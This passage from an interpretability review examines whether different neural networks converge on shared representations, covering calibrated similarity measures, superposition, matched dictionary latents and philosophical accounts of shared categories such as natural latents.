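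The highest overlap in that comparison was about 0.16, so an item shared on average about 1.6 of its ten nearest neighbours. This is about 16 times the chance level of 0.01 but far below the maximum of 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether it indicates strong alignment with some noise or poor alignment with major differences that remain to be explained. They first tried CKA, which showed only a very weak trend. They preferred comparing neighbours because the exact similarity of unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter much.

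### Calibration against shuffled captions

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger models can score higher on similarity without being more alike. One cause is width. If two models have independent random activations of width *d*, their expected CKA on *n* inputs is roughly *d*/(*n* + *d*). For 1,024 inputs, that is 0.5 at a width of 1,024 and 0.89 at a width of 8,192. Real activations vary mainly along fewer directions, so their baseline is lower, but it still rises with width. The chance level for neighbour overlap depends only on the number of neighbours, *k*, and the number of inputs, *n*.

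Depth also inflates scores. Researchers seldom know which layers to compare, so they try every pair and report the highest score, which has the same effect as picking a latent's best partner from a large dictionary. Between a 12-layer model and a 32-layer model, there are 384 pairs.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both with *permutation calibration*:

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest.
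2. Shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to their images, using the same shuffle for every layer.
3. Repeat the whole calculation, including the search for the best pair of layers.
4. Do this a few hundred times, and take the 95th percentile of the scores as the threshold *t*.
5. Report (*s* − *t*)/(1 − *t*), where *s* is the original score, or zero if *s* is below the threshold.

If CKA is 0.60 and the threshold is 0.50, the calibrated score is only 0.20. An overlap of 0.16 with a threshold of 0.02 falls only slightly, to 0.14.

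They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models on the original 1,024 items. Before calibration, CKA rose with the language model's capability (correlation 0.86). After calibration, the correlation was 0.45, and the scores did not increase systematically with model size. Other measures that use all the distances also lost their trends, but the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA sensitive only to small distances showed no alignment after calibration, so the models seem to place the same items close together, but not at the same distances. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker hypothesis, named after Aristotle, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods.

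The upward trend in the global measures largely vanished, but two models can share a good deal of global structure even if larger models share no more of it than smaller ones.

### From a thousand items to fifteen million

How local an item's ten nearest neighbours are depends on the size of the dataset. Among 1,024 assorted Wikipedia images, the nearest neighbour of a red sports car may be the same vehicle in both a vision model and a language model, because the set contains nothing closer. Among a million images, the vision model's nearest neighbour may be a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model's may be a caption about the same make of car. Both are reasonable matches for the sports car, but the two models no longer agree.

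Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, tested this with the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA. They kept the original 1,024 items as queries but searched for their neighbours in much larger collections, up to 15 million captioned images from the web. The overlap between the two models' ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008, and the overlap for the single nearest neighbour fell from 0.058 to 0.001.

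A larger collection makes agreement harder for any two models, so Koepke and colleagues ran the same test on models of the same kind. As the collection grew to a million items, two OpenLLaMA models of different sizes continued to share about 60% of their nearest neighbours, and two DINOv2 models shared between 35% and 45%. The overlap between image and text models still dropped with other models, newly chosen layers, calibration, and captions of about 500 words written by another AI model. But it stayed stable when *k* was always 1% of the collection. They conclude that image and text models share coarse categories but not a fine-grained arrangement.

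An overlap of 0.008 is still about 12,000 times the chance level for 15 million items. Koepke and colleagues argue that identical representations would agree at every level of detail, so an absolute overlap of about 1% can't count as convergence. That is a fair answer to the strong hypothesis, though it doesn't rule out a little shared fine structure. Most of the matches they examined in the large collections, however, were near-duplicates, such as the same picture cropped slightly differently.

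To measure how much agreement is possible, the researchers compared the image–text scores with the scores between two vision models on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. CKA between images and text reached 83% to 92% of the vision models' level. RSA, which here compares how the two models rank the distances between all pairs of inputs, reached only 51% to 58%. The results differ because CKA gives most weight to the directions with the most variance. In one pair of models, three directions accounted for 80% of the CKA weight. RSA was 0.75 with only those three directions and 0.55 with all of them.

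In the same experiment, RSA between images and text within single ImageNet classes reached 77% to 85% of the vision models' level, a higher proportion than for all pairs together. So the models may share more structure within a category than the conclusion "coarse categories only" suggests.

Neighbour overlap can also fall because of the dataset rather than the models. As Koepke and colleagues gradually increased the number of generated images per prompt to 12, the overlap fell from 0.119 to 0.012, because an image's nearest neighbours became other images for the same prompt, whereas the language model's neighbours had to belong to other prompts. CKA stayed between 0.63 and 0.66. The choice of images matters even when they do not share a prompt. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) shows that selecting images by how much vision models agree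 about them can raise or lower the measured agreement between vision and language models.

### Which items are related, and how far apart

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) raises another objection to the local–global contrast. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them, so either difference could explain why one shows a trend and the other doesn't.

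They therefore built a global measure that ignores distances. It uses the *minimum spanning tree*, the set of links that connects all the items with the smallest total length. The score is the fraction of links that the two models' trees share. In the six-text example, model A's tree runs lease–licence–will–soup–stew–cake and model B's runs lease–will–licence–soup–stew–cake. They share three of five links (licence–will, soup–stew and stew–cake), so the score is 0.6.

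To bring distances back in, You and colleagues give each shared neighbour or link a weight of

*w* = exp(−|log *D*ᴬ − log *D*ᴮ| / τ),

where *D*ᴬ and *D*ᴮ are the distances in the two models, rescaled to comparable units, and τ sets the tolerance. If the distances differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 at τ = 1, 0.39 at τ = 0.1 and almost zero at τ = 0.01.

On the same 204 pairs of models, and with the same kind of calibration, tree overlap generally rose with model size, as neighbour overlap did. All 204 pairs scored significantly above chance on both. When the researchers required distances to agree, both scores fell at nearly the same rate:

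| Tolerance τ | Neighbour overlap retained | Tree overlap retained |
|---|---|---|
| No distance requirement | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

A stricter rule can only lower the weights, so some fall is inevitable. The rise with model size also flattened at both scales as the rule became stricter, which is more telling. You et al. conclude that models converge on which items are related, locally and globally, and much less on how far apart the items are. They found the same pattern with video and text.

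Their evidence for global convergence is weaker than their evidence for the role of distance, because the tree mostly reflects local structure. It always links each item to its nearest neighbour, so at least half of its links join nearest neighbours. In the example, the only link between legal texts and recipes is will–soup in model A's tree and licence–soup in model B's. The trees differ in that one global link, and the models still score 0.6. This emphasis on local structure may be why tree overlap and neighbour overlap ranked the 204 pairs almost identically, with a correlation of 0.97.

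### Where the re-examinations conflict

Some of the apparent conflicts come from measuring different things. Gröger and colleagues found no clear trend in CKA as model size changed, while Koepke and colleagues found that the level of CKA between images and text was high. The captions also differed. Koepke and colleagues used long descriptions on ImageNet and argue that the short Wikipedia captions limit agreement even before calibration.

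The results of Gröger and colleagues and of You and colleagues also rarely contradict each other. Both find that models agree much less on the distances between items than on which items are neighbours. They differ over whether the convergence is specifically local. You and colleagues are right that the earlier comparison couldn't settle this, but a tree made largely of nearest-neighbour links doesn't settle it either. A better test would be a global measure that doesn't overlap with nearest-neighbour links, such as whether two models divide the items into the same few large groups.

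Koepke and colleagues also find stable agreement between images and text when the neighbours are about 1% of the items, as with ten out of 1,024. This agreement collapses among much closer neighbours, so the Aristotelian hypothesis fails for images and text if "local" means the closest items in a dense collection. The tree results for images and text come from the same 1,024 items, so the same objection applies to them.

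The studies also differ on whether convergence is continuing. Gröger and colleagues and You and colleagues both tested the language model families from the original study, which were old by 2026. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models, many of them newer. On four tests of reasoning and knowledge, newer models that outperformed the old ones didn't align better with the vision model DINOv2, and the old trend predicted their alignment worse than a simple average did. On two tests closer to ordinary text prediction, the trend partly continued. Koepke and colleagues didn't also improve the vision models, so a fixed vision model may have held the scores down.

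### How superposition lowers the scores

All these studies compare activations, and superposition can make activations differ even when the features are the same. Take four features that two models each store in two dimensions as opposed pairs:

Model A: *h* = (*f*₁ − *f*₂, *f*₃ − *f*₄)

Model B: *h* = (*f*₁ − *f*₃, *f*₂ − *f*₄)

Both models have the same four features, and a ReLU can recover each of them as long as only one is present at a time. But *f*₁ and *f*₂ point in opposite directions in model A and are perpendicular in model B. If the features are uncorrelated and vary equally, linear CKA between the models on a large set of inputs is 0.5.

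*Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) works out the general case. If two models store the same *n* features in *m* dimensions along independent random directions, CKA is about *m*/(*m* + *n*). With 1,000 features in 100 dimensions, that is 0.09, even though sufficiently sparse features could still be recovered from either model. The same happens with RSA and with linear regression from one model's activations to the other's.

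Similarity scores can also rank pairs of models in the wrong order. In simulations by Liu and colleagues, some pairs that shared all their features scored lower than pairs that shared only some, because they stored their features in fewer dimensions. This could also explain trends with model size, since larger models may have to compress their features less, which would raise their scores even if they shared no more features than small models do.

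The calculation assumes that the features are uncorrelated and that the two models' directions are independent of each other. Two networks trained in similar ways may arrange related features alike, in which case the scores would fall less. Liu and colleagues also haven't worked out the effect on neighbour overlap, so it isn't known how much superposition contributes to the low overlaps between images and text.

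If superposition is lowering the scores, comparing latents instead of activations should raise them. In simulations with known features, Liu and colleagues trained a separate sparse autoencoder on each model, and this restored much of the lost agreement. They then compared two real vision models, DINO and CLIP, and found that for most of the layers tested, one model's latents predicted the other model's activations better than the first model's raw activations did. This result is less convincing, because they trained the autoencoders jointly, with an objective that included reconstructing each model's activations from the other's latents. There were also twice as many latents as activation dimensions, and having more predictors can improve a regression's fit.

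### From whole spaces back to features

A high score doesn't show that two models have the same features. Suppose model A's units are the directions for legal text and formal tone from the earlier example, and model B's are the rotated pair. Every distance between passages is the same in both models, so CKA and neighbour overlap are exactly 1, and calibration doesn't change either score. Yet no edit to a single unit in model B would match an edit to one unit in model A.

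CKA can also be high because of a few dominant directions. In the last hidden layer of Kornblith and colleagues' classifiers, which had 64 units, two networks agreed along only about ten directions, the same as the number of classes. Rare features barely affect CKA. A property present in half of the passages has about 2,500 times the variance of an equally strong one present in one passage in 10,000. Linear CKA multiplies the variances from the two models, so it gives the common property about six million times the weight. One model could therefore lack a rare feature, such as one for patents, without noticeably changing CKA.

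A low score also doesn't mean that features are missing, as the two models with four features in common illustrate. Researchers still have to match latents to find out. A whole-space comparison can make that work easier. CKA was very good at finding corresponding layers in networks of the same design, and it makes sense to start by matching dictionaries trained on corresponding layers.

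## What would justify the claim that models share a category

Suppose a researcher matches dictionaries from corresponding layers of two language models and finds a latent in each that fires on contracts. The claim that both models have the category "contract" can mean at least four things, and evidence for the weakest does little to support the strongest.

### Four claims of rising strength

The weakest claim is that the extraction method returned similar latents from both models. A high correlation between the two latents supports this claim if the correlation exceeds a null baseline and both latents reappear in repeated extractions. The claim is about the method's output, and it can be true even of two networks with random weights.

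A stronger claim is that the units correspond, meaning that they track the same property of the text. To support it, she needs passages that have some of the likely properties but not others, like the plain-English lease and the joke menu in the earlier test of a legal-text latent. Each latent must also clearly be the other's best match.

The next claim, that the units play the same causal role, requires interventions. Joshi and colleagues explain why using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "ladder" of questions. From the lowest rung to the highest, the questions are whether A and B occur together, whether changing A changes B, and whether B would have been different on a particular occasion if A had been. Evidence from one rung doesn't justify a claim on a higher one, so correlations between the two latents can't show that they play the same causal role, however many passages are tested.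 In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers about model internals, Joshi and colleagues found that the wording of roughly half could suggest more than the evidence supported.

The strongest claim is that both units stand for the same category in the world. Williams and colleagues describe the underlying problem as what makes a representation stand for cats rather than for cat-shaped things. The same problem arises with contracts. If someone offers to paint a neighbour's fence for $50 and the neighbour accepts, they have usually made a contract, although neither used a legal word. A blank lease form is full of legal words but binds nobody. Two models could have matching latents that fire on the blank form but not on the fence agreement, and neither latent would stand for contracts.

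Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, adopt three conditions from Harding for saying that activations represent a property: the activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information, and the activations must be able to misrepresent. The researcher could test the third condition by copying the relevant part of the activation for a signed lease into the model while it processes the blank form. If the model then treats the form as binding, the activation seems to carry "binding agreement" and not just a style of wording. If the models share the category, the same test should work in both.

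### Why agreement between labels is weak evidence

Matching labels are weak evidence for the strongest claim, even though labels name categories in the world, because whoever writes them, whether a person or a language model, uses the same vocabulary for both dictionaries. If an automatic labeller writes "contracts" for one latent in 500, two dictionaries of 32,768 latents will each contain about 66 with that label. Any "contracts" latent in one model will then match dozens in the other.

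A shared vocabulary can also hide differences. One model might group contracts with treaties and wedding vows, and another might group them with invoices. A labeller with no word for either group could well write "contracts" both times. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the term *alien concepts* for concepts that matter to a model's computation but that people could never understand. If such concepts exist, a labeller would probably give them the nearest familiar name. As a precedent, Joshi and colleagues mention that people's labels gave meaning to arbitrary clusters in topic modelling, a method that groups words by the documents they occur in.

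A more informative test is to label the latent in one model and use that label to predict when the matched latent in the other model fires. The test passages should include near misses, such as treaties and invoices, so that a vague label fails.

### Rival explanations of recurrence

A good match between models' latents can have several causes, and it favours one explanation over another only if it is more probable under the first. If matching latents would turn up 90% of the time when both models had learned a real category, and 80% of the time when they had merely been trained on the same contracts, finding a match multiplies the odds in favour of the real category by 90/80, or 1.125, which is hardly any support. Adding more models trained on the same text doesn't help much, because the shared text would make them likely to match too.

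The researcher therefore needs comparisons in which the explanations predict different results.

| Explanation | Why the latents would recur | Comparison that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction method | The sparsity rule or joint training favours the same units | Apply the method to models given unrelated passages, and apply a method with different assumptions to the original models |
| Generic input statistics | Almost any network passes on patterns such as repeated words | Match randomised copies of both models on the same text |
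| Shared training text | Both models learned from the same documents | Keep the architecture and train on text from separate sources |
| Shared architecture and optimiser | Similar networks trained in the same way reach similar solutions | Keep the text and change the architecture, then the optimiser |
| Real structure in the world | The category helps to predict whatever depends on it | Train on other kinds of data about the same things, and on a simulated world without the category |

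The best design varies both the training text and the architecture. Two collections of text and two architectures give four models. Suppose 60% of latents match when only the architecture differs, 35% when only the text differs, 30% when both differ, and 10% between randomised copies. Shared text would then account for much of the agreement and shared architecture for little. Neither these nor the input statistics would explain the 20 percentage points between 10% and 30%. The comparison of Pythia with Mamba covers only part of this design, because it changed the architecture but kept the training text.

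The remaining agreement may come from shared habits of classification rather than from the world, since people wrote both collections. Agreement between image and text models, which Huh and colleagues cite for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, has a similar weakness, because photographs and captions both record what people found worth recording.

A simulated world would help separate real structure from habits of description. A researcher could generate two sets of stories containing identical contracts. In one set, people who sign a contract usually keep to it or end up in court. In the other, signing makes no difference to what happens next. If models trained on the first set develop a unit for binding agreements and models trained on the second develop only units for legal wording, the difference must come from the consequences of signing.

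### Realism and the no-miracles argument

Realists about features think a network has definite internal variables, which researchers can discover much as physicists discovered subatomic particles. Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend this position with the *no-miracles argument*, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam made for science in general. Scientific theories predict new phenomena with great accuracy, which would be a miracle if the theories were far from the truth. So the theories are probably close to the truth, and the things they posit, such as electrons, probably exist.

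Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply the argument first to networks and then to researchers' explanations of them. A network that predicts new data well plays a role like a theory's, so its representations probably correspond to real structure in the data and hence in the world. A researcher's explanation of the network is also a theory. If it accurately predicts the activations at each layer, and those activations pass Harding's three tests, it would be a strange coincidence for the network to work quite differently. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that the argument could also explain why better models become more alike, since all of them would be approaching the true structure of the data.

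Realism has an advantage here because it explains why an account of a network that fits one set of inputs should also fit new ones. But this argument for realism works only if wrong explanations rarely succeed. Suppose that one in 100 candidate dictionaries has the right features and always passes the researcher's tests, and that wrong dictionaries pass 5% of the time. A dictionary that passes then has only about a 17% chance of being right. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that an earlier formal version of the argument contained a base-rate error of this kind. This problem arises in practice with sparse autoencoders. Dictionaries with random parts come close to trained ones on several standard tests, so success on those tests would not be surprising even if the features were wrong.

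Applying the argument to the network itself raises a different problem for language models, because their success is in predicting text. A model trained on the web probably represents star signs together with the personalities astrologers give them, since this helps it predict horoscopes. Many models may share that category, and it would explain their success at predicting horoscopes, but that success would be no reason to think that people born in early December have similar personalities.

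### Decompositions as tools

Pragmatists doubt that there is a single correct set of features to find. Williams and colleagues compare networks to living things, which biologists study at many levels, from molecules to ecosystems, without treating any one level as the real one. A decomposition that works for controlling a model's outputs may not work for detecting deception. On this view, researchers needn't worry when a larger dictionary splits a latent, because both dictionaries may be useful.

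*Towards a Mathematical Theory of Abstraction* (2021) makes a similar point about abstractions in general, judging them relative to the questions people use them to answer. A frictionless plane, for example, is a good model of an icy slope for estimating how fast a sledge will go, but useless for working out how much the runners heat up.

For a pragmatist, two models share the category "contract" if it is useful to describe both of them that way. The researcher could still test this. She could study how an edit to the contract latent changes one model's answers, use the result to predict the effect of the matching edit in the other model, and check whether her predictions are more accurate than those of someone who ignores the match.

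Joshi and colleagues discuss a strong version of pragmatism from Nanda and colleagues, who would measure progress by success on well-chosen practice tasks that stand in for the real goal. They object that such success is informative only if it rules out internal explanations that would work on the practice task and fail on the real one. A latent for legal wording would find nearly every contract in a law firm's archive, but it would miss the agreement about the fence. Someone who needs to predict where the latent will fail has to find out what it represents, and its usefulness so far doesn't show that. The objection matters most where failures do serious harm. A latent that usually works may be enough for a historian sorting old letters.

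### Relations that outlast their parts

Structuralists look for what models share in relations instead of in single units. The idea comes from the debate about scientific realism, where the philosopher John Worrall pointed out that scientists often abandon the entities of an old theory but keep its mathematical structure, so perhaps the structure is the part to believe in. A structuralist about networks could hold either of two views that Culcu (2025) distinguishes in *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*: *structural realism*, on which structures exist in nature and science discovers them, or *structural idealism*, on which people impose structures on experience to organise and predict it.

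Many single latents disappear when researchers repeat an extraction, rather like the entities of abandoned theories, while the subspaces they occupy are more reproducible. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar finding about circuits. The algorithms that circuits carry out stay relatively consistent over training and across model sizes, even when the components that implement them change. A structuralist could therefore say that two models have the same region for legal documents, and the same relations between that region and others, without claiming that either has a unit for contracts.

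Two models can share a plane and still use different directions within it as their units, as in the earlier example of legal text and formal tone. Interventions could settle whether this difference matters. If moving an activation in any direction within the plane has matching effects in both models, there may be no further fact about which axes are the right ones. If the effects match only along certain directions, those directions are good candidates for shared units.

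### Natural abstractions

The most ambitious case for shared categories starts with a claim about the physical world. Wentworth (2021) proposes in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* that the world "abstracts well", meaning that for most systems, the information that matters far away from the system is much simpler than the system itself, and these simple summaries are the high-level concepts people typically use. The *natural abstraction hypothesis* adds that a wide variety of minds and machines will learn approximately the same summaries. Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) separate this claim about convergence from a particular mathematical account of natural abstractions in *Natural Abstractions*. The distinction is useful because models could converge even if that account were wrong.

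Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give a more recent formal account. ("Latent" here means any hidden variable in a probabilistic model, not an entry in a learned dictionary.) Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two parts of the world, *X*₁ and *X*₂, but may explain them with different hidden variables. A hidden variable Λ *mediates* between the two parts if, once its value is known, neither part gives any more information about the other:

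*P*(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = *P*(*X*₁ | Λ) · *P*(*X*₂ | Λ).

A variable is *redundant* if you can determine it from any one part of the system. A *natural latent* is a redundant variable that is also a mediator. The standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. You can measure it from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and once you know it, learning the detailed state of one chunk adds almost nothing to what you know about a distant one.

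Wentworth and Lorell prove that any mediator determines any redundant variable, because everything *X*₁ and *X*₂ have in common, including the redundant variable, must pass through the mediator. So if Alice's variable is a natural latent, it is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whichever mediator he uses. Only a natural latent gives her this guarantee, because Bob could use either *X*₁ or *X*₂ itself as his hidden variable, since each trivially mediates. Alice's variable is a function of his in both cases only if *X*₁ and *X*₂ each determine it.

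The results allow for small errors. In one example, Carol has a coin whose bias is equally likely to have any value from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two batches nearly always have the same majority, and knowing the second leaves only about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first (a fair coin flip has one bit). The theorem then guarantees that anyone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

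Wentworth and Lorell also suggest why very different systems might come to use natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates, so it suits a system that must predict one part of the world from another through a narrow channel. It is also the largest redundant variable, so it suits a system that can't rely on any single input. They present both reasons as intuitions, not as part of the theorem.

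Natural latents don't always exist. For example, each half of a lease written in French reveals the language, so the language is redundant. But it doesn't mediate between the halves, because they also share the tenant, the address and the rent. Including those details brings the variable closer to a mediator, but if one half states the rent and the other gives only partial evidence of it, the larger variable is no longer redundant. Many categories that people use may likewise fail at least one of these two conditions.

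The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the models share a unit. It shows that Alice's variable is a function of Bob's, but that function can be arbitrarily complicated. If Bob remembers all of *X*₁, for example, he has the information in Alice's variable without representing it separately. For two neural networks whose predictions agree and whose hidden states mediate in the required way, a natural latent would therefore guarantee roughly what a successful nonlinear probe shows.

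### Equal behaviour and different internals

Two theories can make exactly the same testable predictions and still have entirely different internal structures. Philosophers call this *underdetermination*. Wentworth and Lorell start from this problem, which they associate with the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. Joshi and colleagues illustrate it with two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. The filings look and weigh the same, but a magnet reveals the difference. Similarly, *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) points out that two representations can be equivalent on every observation and still differ under intervention.

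*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) studies small networks that each draw a single picture. Such a network takes a pixel's position and returns its colour, so running it on every pixel also produces a picture of each neuron's activation. One of the networks draws a skull and came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing which ones would be parents of the next generation. Kumar and colleagues gave a network of the same design random weights and trained it by gradient descent to copy the skull, which it did almost perfectly.

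The networks were very different inside. The bred network represented the skull's left–right symmetry from an early layer, and some of its neurons corresponded to the eyes, nose or mouth. Changing a single one of its weights could alter the height of the mouth or make the skull wink. In the trained network, the symmetry appeared only in the final layer, and changing a weight distorted the whole picture. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's internals a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because separate mechanisms handle a regularity that one mechanism could handle, and entangled because those mechanisms interfere with things that should be independent.

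Kumar and colleagues tested whether the trained network was just as orderly along some other set of axes. They checked its principal components and also changed its weights in random directions, which doesn't depend on the choice of axes. The trained network's skull image still broke up, while the bred network's kept changing in meaningful ways.

The experiment gives strong reason not to infer shared categories from shared behaviour. The two networks agreed on essentially every possible input, which is a more thorough test than anyone could run on two language models. The result doesn't contradict the theorem about natural latents, because the theorem concerns what information a network has, not whether the network represents it once or in pieces.

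It is much less clear whether large models are fractured in this way. Kumar and colleagues report that GPT-3 correctly added up three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three trials, but gave ten as the total for three chickens, two ducks and four geese. They conclude that it used different algorithms for different objects. But a single unreliable procedure could also produce that mistake, and the example doesn't involve equal behaviour, since one answer was wrong.

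Training by gradient descent doesn't always produce fractured networks either. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that gradient descent finds well-organised solutions to the same kind of problem within a narrow range of depths and connection patterns. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) repeated the Picbreeder experiment with vision-language models instead of human visitors. The resulting skull network was much less fractured than the one trained by gradient descent, but its weights did not neatly control features such as the mouth or eyes.

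To look for fracturing in a category such as number, a researcher could find the units that each model uses to count apples and change them while the model counts bricks. If this alters the brick count in one model but not in the other, the second model probably counts apples and bricks separately. The two models might still have matching latents for every number word.

### Face cells and the logic of inference

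Neuroscientists have had a similar argument about cells that respond to faces. Around 1970, these cells seemed to show that the brain represents objects by having individual cells stand for particular things. Later experiments found that information about faces and objects is spread over many cells, so one cell's response was a poor guide to the whole representation. Researchers then confirmed that stimulating or inactivating face-selective areas affects face perception, but this didn't show what the areas compute. Finding face-selective areas in both monkeys and humans didn't show that either.

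Hu and colleagues draw five principles from this history and warn that every conclusion depends on how researchers made the measurement. The first principle is to treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis. In the prefrontal cortex, researchers excluded the neurons that were selective for information about a task and could still read that information from the rest of the population. Similarly, a model with no single latent for contracts may still represent contracts across many latents.

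The second principle is to distinguish information that is present from information that the system uses, as in Harding's conditions. The third is to distinguish having an effect from having a particular role. When researchers briefly silence one region of a zebra finch's brain, the bird's song breaks down at once, but permanent damage to the same region causes only temporary problems. The sudden silencing also disrupts areas downstream. A related problem in language models is that later components can partly compensate when a researcher removes an attention head. So two contract latents could have the same role but different ablation effects if one model compensates better. To compare roles, the researcher has to say what each latent is supposed to do and predict which words and intermediate activations should change.

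The fourth principle concerns how parts with known roles work together. Before a mouse makes a planned movement, neurons on both sides of its motor cortex show preparatory activity. When researchers briefly silenced one side, the activity there soon recovered, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover. Evidently, each side could maintain the plan and restore it in the other. Two latents for contracts in one model might back each other up similarly, while another model relies on a single latent. Removing the latents one at a time and then together would reveal the difference.

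The fifth principle is to look for what stays the same across seeds, models and conditions, and then reconsider the original choice of unit. If the contract latents keep changing but the same group of legal latents always has the same effects, the group is a better candidate for what the models share.

Hu and colleagues add that a mechanism in a model is at first only a source of hypotheses about the world, because the model may work differently from whatever produced its training data. If both models grouped contracts with wedding vows, and the grouping passed every test of correspondence and causal role, that would be a good reason to ask whether people treat broken vows and broken contracts alike. Answering that question would require studying people and courts.
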